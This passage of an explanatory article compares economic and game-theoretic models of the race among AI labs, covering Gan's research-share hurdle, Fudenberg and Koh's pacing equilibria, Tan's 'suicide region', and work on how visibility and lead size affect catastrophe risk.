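Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The main scenario has N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. These values give a hurdle of 8.3 per cent, made up of 0.25 per cent for discounting, 0.50 per cent because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and 7.5 per cent for the contest.

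Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. Nobody's odds change, and the hazard falls by the whole of V. The only cost is the 0.25 per cent for discounting, so the labs jointly gain from further delay until V has dropped to that level. Gan compares these outcomes:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
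| **They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds** | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| **They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **A common rule with at most 12 months of delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab that gives research only 0.06 per cent of its computing power can still make progress, because total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months the total has grown almost 2,900-fold, and 0.06 per cent of it is more than all the computing power a lab had at the start. Investors probably wouldn't keep paying for that growth if models improved so slowly, and without it the common rule would take much longer than 69 months.

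### Inputs, not forecasts

None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses κ to match, so the model can't show that labs race this hard. If they do, and if a month's delay is worth 8.3 per cent, the model shows that discounting and uncounted hazard can't be the reason, because together they explain a hurdle of only 0.75 per cent.

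The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or makes each lab count all the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If labs first have to count all the hazard, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. The contest is worth 2.5 per cent a month to a lab, but it contributes 7.5 per cent to the hurdle because the lab ignores two thirds of the hazard. The average over the two orders, 65 per cent, is a fairer summary than either figure.

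If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest explains 44 per cent on average, so uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause. A common rule would then lower the risk from 25 to about 4 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model can explain why labs devote half their computing power to research without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although those answers do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

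The outcome is also very sensitive to κ. If a head start matters half as much, racing labs use 8 per cent of their computing power for research and the risk falls to 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 per cent.

Takeoff length matters because the same total risk spread over fewer months makes existing models more dangerous per month. If the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 per cent research share an equilibrium. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the labs go to the 95 per cent limit.

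The assumption that most needs evidence is how fast safety research makes later models safer. Gan sets this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 per cent figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that it also applies to a pause. If time brought no new safety knowledge, a delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Amodei's case for pacing also depends on his argument that researchers can now learn a lot from extra time.

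### More labs, and labs that publish everything

In the main version of Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. With two labs, each uses 11 per cent of its computing power for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each uses 50 per cent, and with four or five, each reaches the 95 per cent limit. This happens because each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

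In this version, the number of labs doesn't affect total danger at a given pace, because each lab's share shrinks as others enter. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed. Gan instead assumes that new labs bring their own computing power. The fixed pool is closer to what happens in a merger or a break-up, and Gan's assumption to a start-up with new investors.

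Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from building AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to end up worse off but still race. Dziuda explains why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

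More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms use part of them for safety, but above the critical number of firms they increase it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

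In Gan's model, open publication removes the race without imposing a limit on speed. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. Whatever a lab adds to the frontier brings forward every lab's arrival and danger in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the two exactly as it would under a common rule. The labs slow to the same pace as under that rule, about 0.06 per cent.

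Real openness is much more limited than this. A developer that publishes a model's weights months after training it has already had a head start, and it may keep its best research private. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. The hazard in this model is loss of control, so it omits the danger that criminals would use what the labs publish.

### One lab slows down

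Gan also has one of the three labs commit to a lower research share while its two rivals choose their best responses. The last column shows how much of the common rule's reduction in risk the single lab achieves:

| Share the restrained lab keeps to | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all three do | Part of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
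| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan rightly concludes that unilateral restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But relative to the size of the cut, a lab loses much less expected value from moderate restraint than from extreme restraint. Under Gan's formulas, a lab that drops to 0.06 per cent cuts its chance of the prize from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even with a safer world, its expected value falls by about a fifth, while its rivals' roughly doubles. A lab that drops from 50 to 10 per cent loses only about 2 per cent of its expected value, because the lower danger almost makes up for its smaller chance at the prize. The risk to everyone falls from 75 to 68 per cent.

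When one lab slows down slightly, Gan finds that its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times a lab's ordinary business, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is three times, which is the prize's value in the main scenario, so a small cut by one lab leaves its rivals' pace unchanged. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. In the terms of the two-lab testing game, the reaction slope can be positive, zero or negative, depending on the size of the prize. With only two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down to some extent.

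The Harris School of Public Policy article is more hopeful. It reports that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, possibly leaving everyone better off. The Harris researchers assume that being first is enormously valuable, and the rivals in Gan's model also slow down when the prize is large enough. The two results differ more on how much this response achieves. In Gan's calculations, it never comes close to making up for the missing rule.

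The White House Accord covers controls and audits but not speed, so it does not change any of the hurdles in Gan's model. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving no computing power for customers. Labs accept this because the model gives no value to revenue during the takeoff period. Real developers have customers to serve and bills to pay, so they would probably offset less of the reduction in risk.

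### When firms expect a response

The labs in Gan's model each choose one pace and can't change it, so none of them can reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. The two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can do both, because they can change speed at any moment, between a complete pause and a maximum. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed g, a fraction of the maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate β.

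In the simplest version the hazard is the same, λ, at any distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms are exactly on the threshold. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α−β) without danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α−β, but a disaster may end them. At a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is then worth

1 / (r − g(α−β)) if both pace, and
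1 / (r + λ − (α−β)) if both race.

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing.

This condition does not guarantee an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own speed and cannot choose between the two outcomes. A firm that stops pacing while its rival continues gains the full (1−g)α in extra growth and loses nothing to faster progress by the rival. If it takes the rival's pace as given, it will keep pacing only if λ ≥ (1−g)α, which is a stricter requirement.

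Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a firm's own development at full speed raises its profit at 30 per cent a year, and its rival's lowers it at 20 per cent. Safety advances at half of full speed, the discount rate is 15 per cent, and the hazard above the threshold is 10 per cent a year. If each firm had to choose one speed forever, the payoffs in years of current profit would be:

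| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
| **Firm races** | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and firms that adjust parametrically would race. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress continuously. If one starts racing, the other can immediately do the same, so the first gets 6.7 instead of 20. Pacing is worth 10, so neither starts racing. With instant responses, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

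Racing can still be an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 6.7 by racing and 3.3 by pacing. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium in this example when the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. Both are equilibria between 5 and 15 per cent, and only pacing is an equilibrium above 15 per cent. In the middle range, parametric firms would always race, but firms that expect a response might not. Which outcome they reach depends on what they believe about each other, and a firm can't change those beliefs just by slowing down.

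Firms that would have kept to a safe pace from the beginning may be unwilling to return to one later. Two firms that are already above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the example, they would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years, but would keep racing if safety needed longer than that to catch up.

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing in this model. The effect of danger is roughly what one would hope for, since firms become more careful as the technology becomes more dangerous. But below the lower limit there is still some danger, which is too small to outweigh the firms' profits but may matter more to the public. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms lose in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the social losses.

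Foresight doesn't always make firms safer, either. In part of the middle range, which includes the example, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each accepts the danger during its rival's turn because its own turn will come. Companies that cooperated in this way would expose everyone else to more risk.

The model has only two firms, and safety advances at a rate, g, that does not depend on what they do. In reality, developers do much of the safety research themselves, so a developer that slowed down and moved staff to safety could raise g and make pacing easier to sustain. Adding more firms would probably make pacing harder to sustain, because all of them would have to believe that breaking away would start a race.

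### A disaster too large to matter

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first circulated in December 2025, considers two players who are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability p, the system is safe and worth V to its owner (here V is a sum of money, not the value of a month). Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

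leader: pV − (1−p)D − I
follower: −(1−p)D.

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the two are compared. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/p, however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1−p)D)/p. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

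With I = 10, p = 0.8 and D = 500, players start to prefer leading when the system is worth 12.5, but the leader expects to gain only above 137.5. At a value of 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so both want to lead. If D rises to 5,000, players still want to lead from 12.5, but the leader expects to gain only above 1,262.5. A larger disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from trying to lead.

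Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to strike first. A player in the AGI race gains no safety by holding back if its rival is about to deploy anyway.

That last condition is the weak point, because the follower's payoff assumes that someone deploys. If both players waited, neither would lose anything, and under Tan's formula for p, more research time would raise the chance of a safe system. At a value of 100, both would prefer waiting to leading and losing 30. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, arguing that the race is already under way, and cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when players decide before the race starts. Tan's players therefore compare leading with following and ignore whether their own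 restraint would make the rival wait. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do consider this, which is why the size of the danger affects their decisions.

Tan's result is strongest when a player believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent. The disaster terms no longer cancel, and being first is worth an extra 0.05 × 500 = 25. That exceeds the investment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the system were worth nothing to it. A larger potential disaster now gives it more reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom has justified being at the frontier partly by the need for a responsible developer there. Both players can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

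Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to require a developer to post collateral before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without independent safety certification. To match what would be best for both players together, the collateral would have to be 2D, or 1,000 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. The second remedy is to share the prize, as in a windfall clause. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of the value, which is nearly an equal split and far more than any developer has offered.

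Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. The labs' pauses after the break-ins of 2026 are weak evidence for or against this, because most were short and no lab was then deciding whether to deploy a system that would settle the race.

### What rivals can see

Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on firms responding quickly to a rival's progress, which they can't do if they don't know about it. Developers often use a new AI model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by hiding each firm's capability from its rival for a fixed lag. A firm that breaks away can then race unnoticed until the lag ends. By the time its rival starts to race, the first firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

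With the same invented numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 5.8 years if the hazard is 10 per cent a year. The longest sustainable lag falls to one year at 6 per cent and six months at 5.5 per cent. At 15 per cent or more, the lag doesn't matter because a firm prefers to pace even if its rival never responds. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

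Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This would not work if the evaluators could only check a company's safety procedures and couldn't tell its rivals how capable its models are. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, so a secret race could be more dangerous than their analysis implies.

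In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe an earlier model in which trust matters as much as visibility. A firm that stops can't start again, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has. If firms see each other's moves immediately and each knows the other is rational, the race eventually ends, though it may go further than a monopolist would. A firm may keep going because it mistakenly believes its rival is about to stop. If news travels too slowly, the firms may never stop, because each would learn of the other's decision too late to reciprocate. If firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

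These results favour openness, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that a race is often most dangerous when everyone can see how close it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, help explain the difference. They keep the older model's trade-off between safety and speed, but the team with the highest score is no longer certain to win. Its chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on how decisive the race is. For example, a team with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99 per cent chance if it is 50.

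In this model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the most decisive race possible. In the newer model, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, and the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. This is closer to the position of frontier developers, whose models can cause accidents even if they are not the best on the market.

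According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a larger capability gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The paper models a race in which players can wait and learn more before they use the technology. Presumably, a player that can tolerate losing gives up when it falls far behind, while one that dreads losing gambles on an unsafe system because it can no longer win by working carefully. Export controls that widen the American lead over China could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much China's leaders fear coming second.

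Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and do harm near its end. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can take its time. If they report that the rival is weeks away, the player that is behind may deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such final sprint, because no single moment decides the winner and both firms keep earning profits.

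The disagreement over openness is therefore mostly about how decisive a small lead would be. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals still has only a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. If that is realistic, developers have little reason to panic when they learn that a rival is a few weeks ahead, and seeing each other's progress should help them keep to a common pace. If AI begins to build its own successors quickly, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive, and learning that a rival has one could make developers race faster.
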